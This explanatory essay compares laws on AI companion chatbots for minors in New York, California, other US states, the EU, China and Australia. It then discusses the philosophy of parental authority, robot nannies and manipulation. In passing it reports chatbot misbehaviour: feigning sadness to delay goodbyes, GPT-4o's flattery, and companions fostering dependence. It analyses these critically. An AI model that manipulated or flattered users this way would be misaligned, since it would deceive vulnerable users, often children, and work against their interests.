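The law defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows is under 18. The Business Council, a New York business group, opposed an earlier version in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that this definition contradicts the duty to check ages. The two are compatible if a company must make a reasonable check but is not liable when a 15-year-old gets past it. However, the company then has little reason to look for children its check has missed.

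Only the attorney general can enforce the law, although BillTrack50 describes an early version that also let individuals sue. A court can order penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law does not specify how to count violations, so if a company shows one banned feature to 1,000 children, the maximum penalty could be $25,000 or $25 million.

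### The state's earlier companion law

New York already had a law on AI companions, which took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects users of all ages. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempts products mainly designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Companies must tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. They must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Fines help pay for suicide prevention, according to WSHU (2025).

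The new law leaves the earlier one in force. It uses the same definition of a companion but drops the exemptions, so it clearly covers general-purpose chatbots, which the earlier law may not. It bans encouraging suicide but, unlike the earlier law, does not require a crisis referral. If the earlier law exempts ChatGPT, neither law requires OpenAI to give a suicidal teenager in New York a helpline number, though OpenAI says ChatGPT already directs people to help.

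### California's two laws

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, relies mainly on disclosure and crisis referrals. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. According to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*, Steyer called the law "basically a Nothing Burger".

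In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new chatbot, and to pay for independent audits. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. The rule about breaks might apply to the "one more thing" farewell, which New York's law does not seem to cover.

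By default, the chatbot will not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications. A child will get at most one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf.

These duties begin on 1 July 2027. Adam's Law also removes SB 243's special duties towards minors. It seems to do so six months earlier, so California could have weaker protections for children in early 2027 than it has now.

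### Other states, Congress and other countries

Twelve states had laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, including New York's earlier one. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), found that all twelve require companies to disclose that users are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Ten had extra rules for minors. Washington also forbids chatbots to claim to be human to users of any age. Connecticut bars a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company can reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

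California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar rule in 2025 because he thought it might cut children off from chatbots altogether. ArcaMax reports that Meta opposed the bill and that a technology trade association lobbied against it.

Congress has left most of the regulation of children's chatbots to the states. The CHATBOT Act, introduced by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). The Associated Press reported in late October that Congress had still done little to regulate AI.

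By contrast, the European Union's AI Act has since February 2025 banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to age, to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It does not single out companions, and a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the likely harm.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates a human personality. The rules would require a guardian's consent before a child uses such a service for emotional companionship, and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. If a user talked explicitly of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation. Australia's industry codes, which have applied to chatbots since March 2026, focus on content, requiring companies to keep children away from sexual material and material that encourages self-harm.

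### A 14-year-old's evening

Suppose a 14-year-old boy uses a general-purpose chatbot for 90 minutes of homework, with a break in the middle. At ten that night he tells it that his friends have stopped speaking to him, and he wants to talk for another hour. The laws would affect the second conversation in different ways:

| Law | Does it cover his chatbot? | Effect on the night-time conversation |
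|---|---|---|
| New York's earlier law | Doubtful | If it applies, a notice that he is not talking to a human, and a crisis referral if he mentions suicide |
| New York from January 2027 | Yes | No claims of friendship or feeling, and no use of what he confided last week |
| California's SB 243 | Probably | A crisis referral if he mentions suicide; no break reminder, because he stops before three hours |
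| Adam's Law from July 2027 | Probably | Ends after 30 minutes unless a parent has changed the limit |
| EU AI Act | Yes | None, unless the chatbot manipulates him or exploits his age in a seriously harmful way |
| China's draft rules | Only if it imitates a human personality for emotional interaction | A guardian's consent, and a person takes over if he talks explicitly of suicide |
| Australia's codes | Yes | No sexual material or encouragement of self-harm |

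California's time limit covers both homework help and conversations about loneliness, so the boy's algebra uses up most of the time he could have spent talking about his friends. When he reaches the limit, he might go to bed or talk to his mother, but he might also be cut off just as he was about to say something important. New York would let him keep talking all night, but would not let the chatbot call itself his friend.

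Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text of California's new law is less strict. When the threat is credible and imminent, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line, so parents may not hear about every such conversation.

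None of these laws requires a chatbot to comfort a child well. All of them would allow a reply as clumsy as the one the toy Gabbo gave a sad three-year-old.

### Privacy and useful tools

Age checks inconvenience adults and can expose personal information. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, proposes that parents mark a child's account once, when they set up a phone or computer. Apps with age-restricted content would then have to check for that "child flag". This would collect less information than New York's system, but it would protect only children whose parents had set the flag. Similarly, under Adam's Law, operating systems and app stores pass on the user's age bracket. A company that does not determine ages must give everyone the child's version.

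Companies might also find it simpler to exclude teenagers than to build a separate version for them. The Business Council warned that the New York bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. Stanciuc (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, reports a similar warning from a technology group about tutoring. However, trials of AI tutors suggest that tutoring may not need the banned features. The tutors on Eedi's platform taught by asking questions and giving hints about mistakes, which the law allows.

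The law's vague wording threatens tutoring more than its ban on false friendship does. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A tutor that says "I think your second paragraph is stronger" may be giving feedback or a personal opinion. James could settle many such cases by publishing examples before companies decide that serving teenagers is too risky.

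### Free speech

New York's law regulates what a chatbot may say, so a company could challenge it under the First Amendment. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the studies the state relied on showed only correlation. Much of the evidence on AI companions and children has the same weakness. But in 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, which makes New York's ban on sexual material easier to defend than its ban on flattery. If a court struck down one ban, the others would remain in force because the law makes its parts separable.

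New York could argue that the law regulates product design, and point to Judge Conway's decision to let claims about Character.AI's design proceed. It could add that adults can still use the banned features after an age check. But the ban on offering opinions, even about a poem, would be hard to defend as a design rule.

The federal government might also challenge the law. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a presidential order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws on free-speech and commerce grounds. Unlike an act of Congress, the order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

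### Lobbying and the patchwork

Technology companies have also been trying to write rules in ways that exempt some of their main products, McQue (2026) reports for NPR in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examines similar bills in six states. All but Georgia's contained an exception for web applications that could exempt Google's and Meta's chatbots, and the most restrictive bills allowed only the attorney general to sue.

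Cynthia Montoya, the mother of Juliana Peralta, testified against a chatbot bill in Colorado. A fellow witness called that bill "worse than doing nothing" in *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*. A weak law could do harm if companies used it to argue that they had already met their obligations. But industry support does not prove that a law is weak. OpenAI backed Adam's Law, which limits how long children can use the company's product and lets families sue.

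Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026 and warned that a patchwork of laws would be costly to follow and would not protect children well. State requirements already differ in awkward ways. California will require companies to keep records of some conversations about self-harm for at least three years, while New York will stop a chatbot from using what a child said in an earlier session. Protection will also depend on where a child is, since New York's law does not cover someone using a chatbot in New Jersey.

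A single federal standard would solve these problems, but a weak one that overrode state laws could leave children in New York and California worse off. In the meantime, researchers could learn from the differences between state laws by comparing changes in teenagers' loneliness and chatbot use in New York and neighbouring states after January 2027.

### What parents can decide

Newsom defended California's new laws by saying that parents "can't compete with the engineering, can't compete with the algorithms." Ambrose would rather give parents better controls, because families' wishes and children's needs vary. Both have a point. A mother can judge better than a legislator whether her son should talk to a chatbot at night, but only if she knows he is doing it. In the Australian survey, fewer than half of the parents whose child had used a companion app knew about it.

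California's limits apply until someone changes them, which suits parents who do not know their child uses a chatbot. Parents can relax the limits or, for a child under 16, block the chatbot. New York does not let parents permit the features it bans, so Simone and Malcolm Collins, who want AI friends for their children, could not approve one there.

Parental controls can also put a child off asking for help. A girl who wants to tell someone that her father hits her may say nothing if she expects the chatbot to alert him. Adam's Law excuses a company from notifying a parent when that could put the child at risk of serious harm, but the company would have to recognise the risk from the conversation. By January 2028, companies must also test with real children and parents whether families can find and use the controls.

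## Who should raise a child, and who may shape a person's choices

Legislators who argue over parental controls assume that parents should be in charge of their children. That assumption would be harder to defend if a machine could raise children better than parents can. No machine can do so now, but imagining one helps to show what justifies parents' authority.

### The best available parent

The philosopher Anca Gheaus thinks that wanting to raise a child gives an adult no claim to do it. *The best available parent* (Gheaus, 2021) starts from a principle that liberals apply to adults, that nobody may control another person's life for the controller's own sake. Control needs the person's consent or, without it, a justification based on that person's interests and other people's. A baby cannot consent, so Gheaus concludes that the right to raise her should go to whoever would serve her interests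 best, among those who are willing and can do it without violating anyone else's rights.

Gheaus's 2026 essay *The Best Available Parent*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, compares parents with the guardian of an adult who cannot manage alone. An older brother might badly want the role, but his wish matters only if it would make him a better guardian. Gheaus accepts that parents have a duty to care for a child they chose to create, but denies that this entitles them to keep out someone who would raise the child better. Similarly, a man who has pushed you into a river must be ready to save you, but he can't insist on doing it himself when a faster swimmer is about to dive in.

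Several qualifications make Gheaus's view less drastic than it sounds. A newborn already has a relationship with the woman who carried her, which may make that woman the best available parent. The principle also applies only to who first becomes a child's parent, because losing people she is attached to badly harms a child. Trivial advantages, such as singing slightly nicer lullabies, perhaps should not count. Gheaus also separates authority over a child from a close relationship with the child. The best available parent gets the authority, but anyone whose company would benefit the child may seek a relationship with her, and parents may not shut such people out for their own convenience.

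Gheaus has human candidates in mind. Her view becomes much more demanding if machines can also be candidates, because a company can copy software. She imagines two girls, Julie and Jane, and two adults who each want to raise one child. The first adult would be the best parent for either girl, and the second would be very good for Julie and slightly less good for Jane. Gheaus favours giving Jane to the first adult and Julie to the second, because that is best for the girls overall. But a machine that would be a better parent than either adult could raise both girls and every other child, leaving neither adult with a child.

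*Sufficientarian Parenting Must be Child-Centered* (Gheaus, 2017) also argues that if good parents could lose a child to better ones, many loving people would be too frightened to become parents, and most children would be worse off. This argument for leaving children with their parents would weaken if machines could care for children in place of those missing parents. A five-year-old's attachment to her parents would still protect them from losing her, but a couple expecting a baby would have only the bond formed in pregnancy.

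### Why the parents' interests might count

Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift agree with Gheaus that parents' rights over a child should depend entirely on what the child needs, but they disagree with her about who may become a parent. In *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity* (2015), they argue that an adult's interest in raising a child also counts in deciding this, so a parent has to be good enough but need not be the best available.

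Brighouse and Swift think parents have an interest in raising a child well, not in being obeyed. A parent is responsible for someone who cannot leave, whose mind the parent will inevitably shape, and who loves the parent without having considered whether to. Doing this well, they think, adds something to many adults' lives that friendship and marriage cannot supply.

A child might ask why she should accept a worse upbringing for an adult's benefit. One answer is that she will become an adult herself. Over her whole life, she may do better with a slightly less skilled parent and a secure chance of having children than under a system that reserves children for the most skilled. Gheaus objects that some children die young and others never become parents, so they get the worse upbringing without the later benefit. She also imagines a place where disasters keep happening and everyone takes turns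 as victim and rescuer. Even there, she thinks, it would be disrespectful to let a slow rescuer prolong someone's suffering because rescuing is fulfilling.

Brighouse and Swift reply that childhood is not a disaster, and that children may go on to have better lives than their parents. They imagine a parent talking to a child who will never want children of her own. The parent tells her that raising her was wonderful, and that she has no complaint because the parent was good enough. Whether this would satisfy her probably depends on how much she had missed.

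In *Won't Somebody Please Think of the Parents?* (2022), Liam Shields, another philosopher, argues that Gheaus's view already gives weight to adults' interests. It considers only people who are willing to be parents, so it puts a gifted adult's freedom to do something else above the interests of a child who would have thrived with that adult. Shields adds that if a relationship is worth continuing, it must also have been worth starting, which gives would-be parents an interest as well as existing ones. Machines would avoid the problem about willingness, since a company could build as many as children needed without asking anyone to give up a career, but Shields's point about would-be parents would still apply.

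In *Parents’ Rights, Children’s Religion*, Swift supposes that robots could raise children as well as parents do, or "maybe even a bit better", and that someone proposes banning parenting and leaving the job to them. He thinks people could reasonably refuse, because being a parent contributes so much to so many lives that keeping the option could be worth any loss to children.

The answer is less comfortable if the robots are much better than parents, for example if they halved a child's risk of serious depression in later life. Brighouse and Swift leave open whether "good enough" is a fixed standard or depends on the alternatives. If it depends on the alternatives, ordinary parents could fall below it simply because the robots had improved. If it is fixed, children may have to bear a large and avoidable loss so that adults can be parents.

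Most families would not face this choice, because parents could use the machine and remain parents, as Carl Shulman expects. This arrangement fits Gheaus's distinction between authority and closeness, since parents would make the important decisions and the machine would provide much of the company. But if her rule about other adults extends to machines, parents would exceed their rights if they refused a clearly beneficial machine nanny only because they disliked sharing their daughter's affection.

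### Authority, love and blame

Whether a machine could be a parent, rather than just a useful nanny, depends partly on what kind of authority it could hold. Brighouse and Swift distinguish everyday control, such as stopping a child from hitting her brother, from larger decisions about her school, diet or religion. A machine could exercise everyday control on the parents' behalf, as a babysitter does. However, Brighouse and Swift think discipline works best when it comes from someone the child loves, because it aims to get her to adopt the rules as her own. A robot she did not love would do this badly, and one she loved would be taking over a central part of the parents' role.

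If a machine made larger decisions for a child, such as choosing her school, it would be applying goals that her parents had set and a company had built into the software. The company would therefore share authority over her, even if nobody intended this. Under Gheaus's principle, it would have to justify that authority by the child's interests, not its revenue.

Swift writes that children need particular adults whom they experience as loving them. A convincing machine might provide that experience. If the love also has to be real, the machine would have to feel something, and nobody knows how to establish whether it does. Swift doubts that a human parent who "robotically executes" an official manual could give a child the responsiveness she needs, but a machine that improvised well could seem warmer than a parent reading from a script. His argument about adults' interests would support a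 machine as a parent only if it had a life of its own that raising a child could enrich.

Nick Hawes, a professor of AI and robotics at Oxford, raises the question of responsibility in The Independent. A mother who loses her temper can apologise and try to improve, and she can lose custody if she does serious harm. A machine can produce an apology, but it has nothing to lose. Its maker can pay compensation and correct the fault in every copy, which helps other children in a way that one mother's improvement cannot. But nobody at the company has to win back the child's trust, and the parents would have to answer for choosing a product they could not inspect.

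### Parenting that nobody needs

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the idea further than Swift. He asks what people would live for if technology had solved every practical problem. Caring for children seems a good candidate, but he thinks a superintelligent machine could do that better too. In a passage quoted by Cuthbertson in *AI and the meaning of life*, he writes that you would then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting".

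According to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Bostrom's ideal nanny is "flawed in all the right ways", so it would not help parents to argue that children learn from their parents' mistakes. If being misunderstood taught Arthur to communicate, the nanny could misunderstand him exactly as often as was good for him. Chace, reviewing the book, notes a further problem for parents who look to children for their purpose, which is that raising children would occupy only a small part of their lives if people lived for many centuries.

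Bostrom thinks relationships may keep some of their value. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he says there is value in continuing an existing relationship between two people. If a robot secretly replaced a father and nobody could tell the difference, the child would still have lost something, because a different being would be playing his part. This gives the father of a six-year-old a reason not to be replaced, but it gives less reason to someone who has no child yet, since there is no relationship to continue.

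Families with enough money already face a version of this question. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, asked people on Twitter to judge a parent who hires a "supernanny", more fun and enriching than the parent, to play with a toddler in the parent's place. About half called this good or acceptable parenting and half called it bad or very bad, according to Rodriguez and Wiblin. People who answer a podcaster's poll are not a representative sample, but the even split suggests the case divides people who have thought about it.

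Wiblin thinks the nanny case separates two things that usually go together, because the nanny provides all the enrichment while the parent misses a chance for the child to love that parent in particular. He doubts that love requires whole weekends of play, since he and many others are close to parents who often told them to amuse themselves. 80,000 Hours reports that he also thinks parents' wellbeing should count as much as their children's. Gheaus could accept some of this. She does not ask parents to become their children's slaves, partly because children learn from them how to balance their own needs with other people's. But she rejects using the parent's wellbeing to settle who gets control of the child.

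The supernanny example is more useful for thinking about home robots than Bostrom's utopia, because a parent can hire a supernanny for just an afternoon. A father who sleeps that afternoon may be better company at dinner. But if he hires her every afternoon for ten years, his daughter may hardly know him, even if she is well educated and happy.

### Influence that no upbringing can avoid

Whoever raises a child will shape what she values, so shaping her values cannot be wrong in itself. Swift discusses parents who say prayers before meals. Their children will probably absorb some of their faith, but parents who hid every conviction would be too guarded for the closeness children need. That closeness also threatens a child's independence, because she wants to please her parents and be like them, whether they are religious or atheist.

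Swift thinks parents may share their lives with a child, knowing that this will influence her, but overstep if they intend to make her adopt their religious views. He considers teaching honesty and respect for others part of a parent's job, because other people have a stake in whether a child learns them. Many religious parents reject this limit on religious upbringing, because they care more that a child finds the truth than that she finds it for herself.

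The limits on a machine's influence over a child would need to differ from those on a parent's. A machine has no faith of its own to share, so much of its influence comes from what its makers and owners chose or failed to prevent. A mother whose daughter grows up to share her politics can fairly say she was only being herself, but a company could not use that defence if its robot had the same effect.

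### Five ways to tell when influence is wrong

Some influence is wrong because it bypasses a person's judgement. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as "hidden influence" that subverts someone's power to decide. Their 2019 paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulators target weaknesses in how people make decisions. An app that learned that a woman spends more when she is lonely, and sent its offers late on Sunday nights, would fit both descriptions.

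Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to show the loss by experiment. A woman whom an app manipulates into buying a lamp she doesn't need has been treated badly, but she still runs her own life. That may no longer be true if the app does this to her every week for years. Bypassing judgement is also often harmless with small children, as when a father waves a toy to draw a toddler away from a hot oven.

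A second test is openness, and one way to apply it is to ask whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. A tutor can tell a pupil that it is holding back the answer to make her think, and the hints still help. A chatbot that feigns sadness to delay a goodbye would have much less influence if it admitted it was pretending. But openness doesn't make every influence acceptable, since a guilt trip can work even on someone who recognises it.

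It also matters whose interests the influence serves. Gheaus, Brighouse and Swift all require parents to use their power for the child's benefit, and a company that tunes a toy to sell subscriptions fails that requirement. Good intentions are not enough either, because the method can still be wrong, as when a doctor lies to a patient for the patient's own good.

Later endorsement is a limited guide to how to treat people who cannot yet judge for themselves, because the treatment may shape what they endorse. A boy who hates piano practice at eight may be grateful for it at twenty, but the practice may have produced his gratitude. If 90% of people with a strict religious upbringing were glad of it, and 90% of people with a secular upbringing were glad of theirs, the test could not help a parent choose between them. An upbringing that discouraged all doubt might score highest, because the people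 it produced would be less likely to question it.

The test is harder to cheat, and the person's approval means more, if she knows how the influence worked and has lived among people who grew up differently. Even then, her upbringing will have affected how she judges the alternatives. Her approval is weak evidence if rejecting the influence would have meant losing her family.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg asked what a child will still be able to choose, rather than relying on approval. He argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until the child grows up. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) gives his example of a baby who cannot yet walk. Cutting off her legs would already violate her right to walk later. Feinberg wanted a child to reach adulthood "with as many opportunities as possible".

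No parent can keep every opportunity open. A girl who trains as a gymnast for twenty hours a week has less time for the violin, and one who does a little of everything may excel at nothing. Feinberg argued that parents should follow the child's natural tendencies. An AI that observed her all day might spot those tendencies sooner than a busy parent, but it could also create them. If it offers more chess puzzles because she enjoyed the first one, she may take up chess and never find out that she would have loved the drums.

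### Adjusting how far a child bonds with a robot

Shulman's robot nanny is a hard case for all these tests. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggests that parents could "tweak a parameter" to manage how far the child bonds with the nanny instead of with them. Suppose a two-year-old starts running to the robot when she falls over, and her parents turn the setting down. The robot then becomes slower to comfort her when one of them is home.

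Compare a man who asks an AI assistant to help him stop looking at his phone in bed. It locks his apps at eleven and, if he protests, reminds him how tired he was last week. He can cancel the arrangement the next morning. Both systems change what someone wants, but they do very differently on the tests:

| Test | The child and the robot | The man and his phone |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bypass judgement? | Yes, though she is too young to judge the matter | For a moment at night, by a method he chose |
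| Is it open? | To her parents but not to her | Yes |
| Whose ends does it serve? | Hers or her parents', depending on why they did it | His, unless the company wants to keep him dependent |
| Would the person endorse it later? | Perhaps, but the setting may affect her answer | He endorsed it beforehand and can review it |
| Does it keep the future open? | Only if she stays secure and can form other bonds | Yes, because he can stop |

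The parents' motive matters most. They have a good reason to act if they fear that their daughter will lose confidence in them and that the robot may not be there in five years, but not if they are simply jealous. Brighouse and Swift would agree with Gheaus, although they give adults' interests more weight. In their theory, those interests help determine who becomes a parent, but once someone is a parent, only the child's interests can justify keeping others away from her. In practice the motives are hard to separate, because jealous parents can persuade themselves that they are acting for the child.

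The method and timing of changing a child's bond with a machine also matter. A robot that hesitates while a child cries leaves her in distress, whereas one that picked her up at once and carried her to her mother might shift the bond without doing so. Gheaus holds that once a child has a close and beneficial bond with another adult, her parents must allow it to continue even if that is somewhat worse for them. If the same is true of a machine, parents have more freedom to limit the bond from the beginning than to weaken it after a year.

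Asking the daughter at twenty would not settle the matter, because she will probably be glad she grew up closest to her parents if the setting was low, and may be equally glad the robot was always there if it was high. Better evidence would be whether, as a child, she had someone to run to when she was hurt and explored with confidence. Her parents could also tell her about the setting when she was old enough to understand, and if they would be ashamed to, they probably have the wrong reason for using it.

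Parents have long worried about nannies growing too close to a child, and some have dismissed nannies for it. But a human nanny cannot reduce her affection by 20% on request, and she can tell the parents they are making a mistake or refuse to leave a child crying. A robot that simply obeyed the parents' affection setting would remove that check. But parents who are often away could turn the setting up so that their daughter had someone dependable, which might be better for her than waiting for them.

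### When a relationship changes what a person wants

The man with the phone is in a much better position than the child, but his case can also go wrong. At midnight he may tell the assistant to unlock his apps and mean it. If it refuses, it overrules what he wants now in favour of what he wanted at noon. Most people would side with the earlier wish, because he was rested and had thought about it. That is less clear if the assistant helped to form that wish over a year of nightly conversations.

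Developers usually try to align an AI system with what its users want. In 2025 Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, and a different group of colleagues argued that this is not enough when the system has a continuing relationship with a user, because the relationship changes what the user wants. They called for "socioaffective alignment", which means judging how a system behaves within the relationship that it and the user create. They asked whether the system serves the user's long-term good as well as their immediate pleasure, whether the user's choices remain their own, and what happens to the user's relationships with people.

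The British trial shows why satisfying preferences is a poor guide, since the relationship-seeking chatbots increased people's wish for AI companionship without measurably improving their emotional health. A company could truthfully say it was giving people what they wanted, even though its product had helped create that want.

Socioaffective alignment does not remove the difficulty with later endorsement. Someone still has to decide what is good for a user in the long term. An assistant that discouraged a woman from talking to it so that she would see her friends would also be steering her. The man's arrangement is easier to defend because he chose the goal before the assistant had much influence on him and can check the result by how well he sleeps. A two-year-old has no earlier preferences to consult, so anyone applying the idea to her needs a view about what is good for children, and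 parents disagree about that.

### One adviser for millions of people

Parents also change what their children want, and nobody licenses them or tests their methods. One reason to demand more of a machine, even if that seems unfair, is that a single model may make the same mistake with everyone, while different parents make different mistakes. Suppose ten million children each have a 1% chance that their parents will badly discourage them from making friends. About 100,000 children will be harmed, but most of their classmates will not. Now suppose that one model raises all ten million and has a 1% chance of the same fault. The expected number of harmed children is still 100,000, but the actual number will be either zero or ten million.

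The second risk is worse, though the average doesn't show it, because a society can help 100,000 lonely children more easily than it can recover from raising a whole generation of them. Small influences also add up when they all point the same way. If one parent nudges a child's politics slightly to the left, a neighbour may offset that by nudging their own child to the right. A model that moved everyone's opinions two points out of 100 in the same direction would have little effect on any one person but could decide an election.

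Differences between homes also help children think for themselves. Swift favours schools that mix children from different backgrounds, partly because meeting other ways of life leads a child to reflect on her own. If the same AI model had helped raise her and all her classmates, fewer of them might be able to show her what it had left out.

Some of these objections have good answers. Parents in the same country vary less than they seem to, since most share a language, a school system and much of their entertainment. A model could also adapt to each family, for example by including prayers only where the parents want them. Unlike with parents, researchers can test a model before it reaches anyone, and a company can correct a fault everywhere within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

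But a fault is easy to correct only if someone notices it. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious, whereas an AI nanny that made children slightly too reliant on its approval might seem excellent for fifteen years. Adapting the nanny to each family might not help, because the same fault could affect very different conversations. Many parents would also leave the bonding control at the manufacturer's default, so a few engineers could decide how close millions of children were to their parents. Families would be safer if they used models from several independent developers, and if each company had to publish its default setting and the reasons for it.
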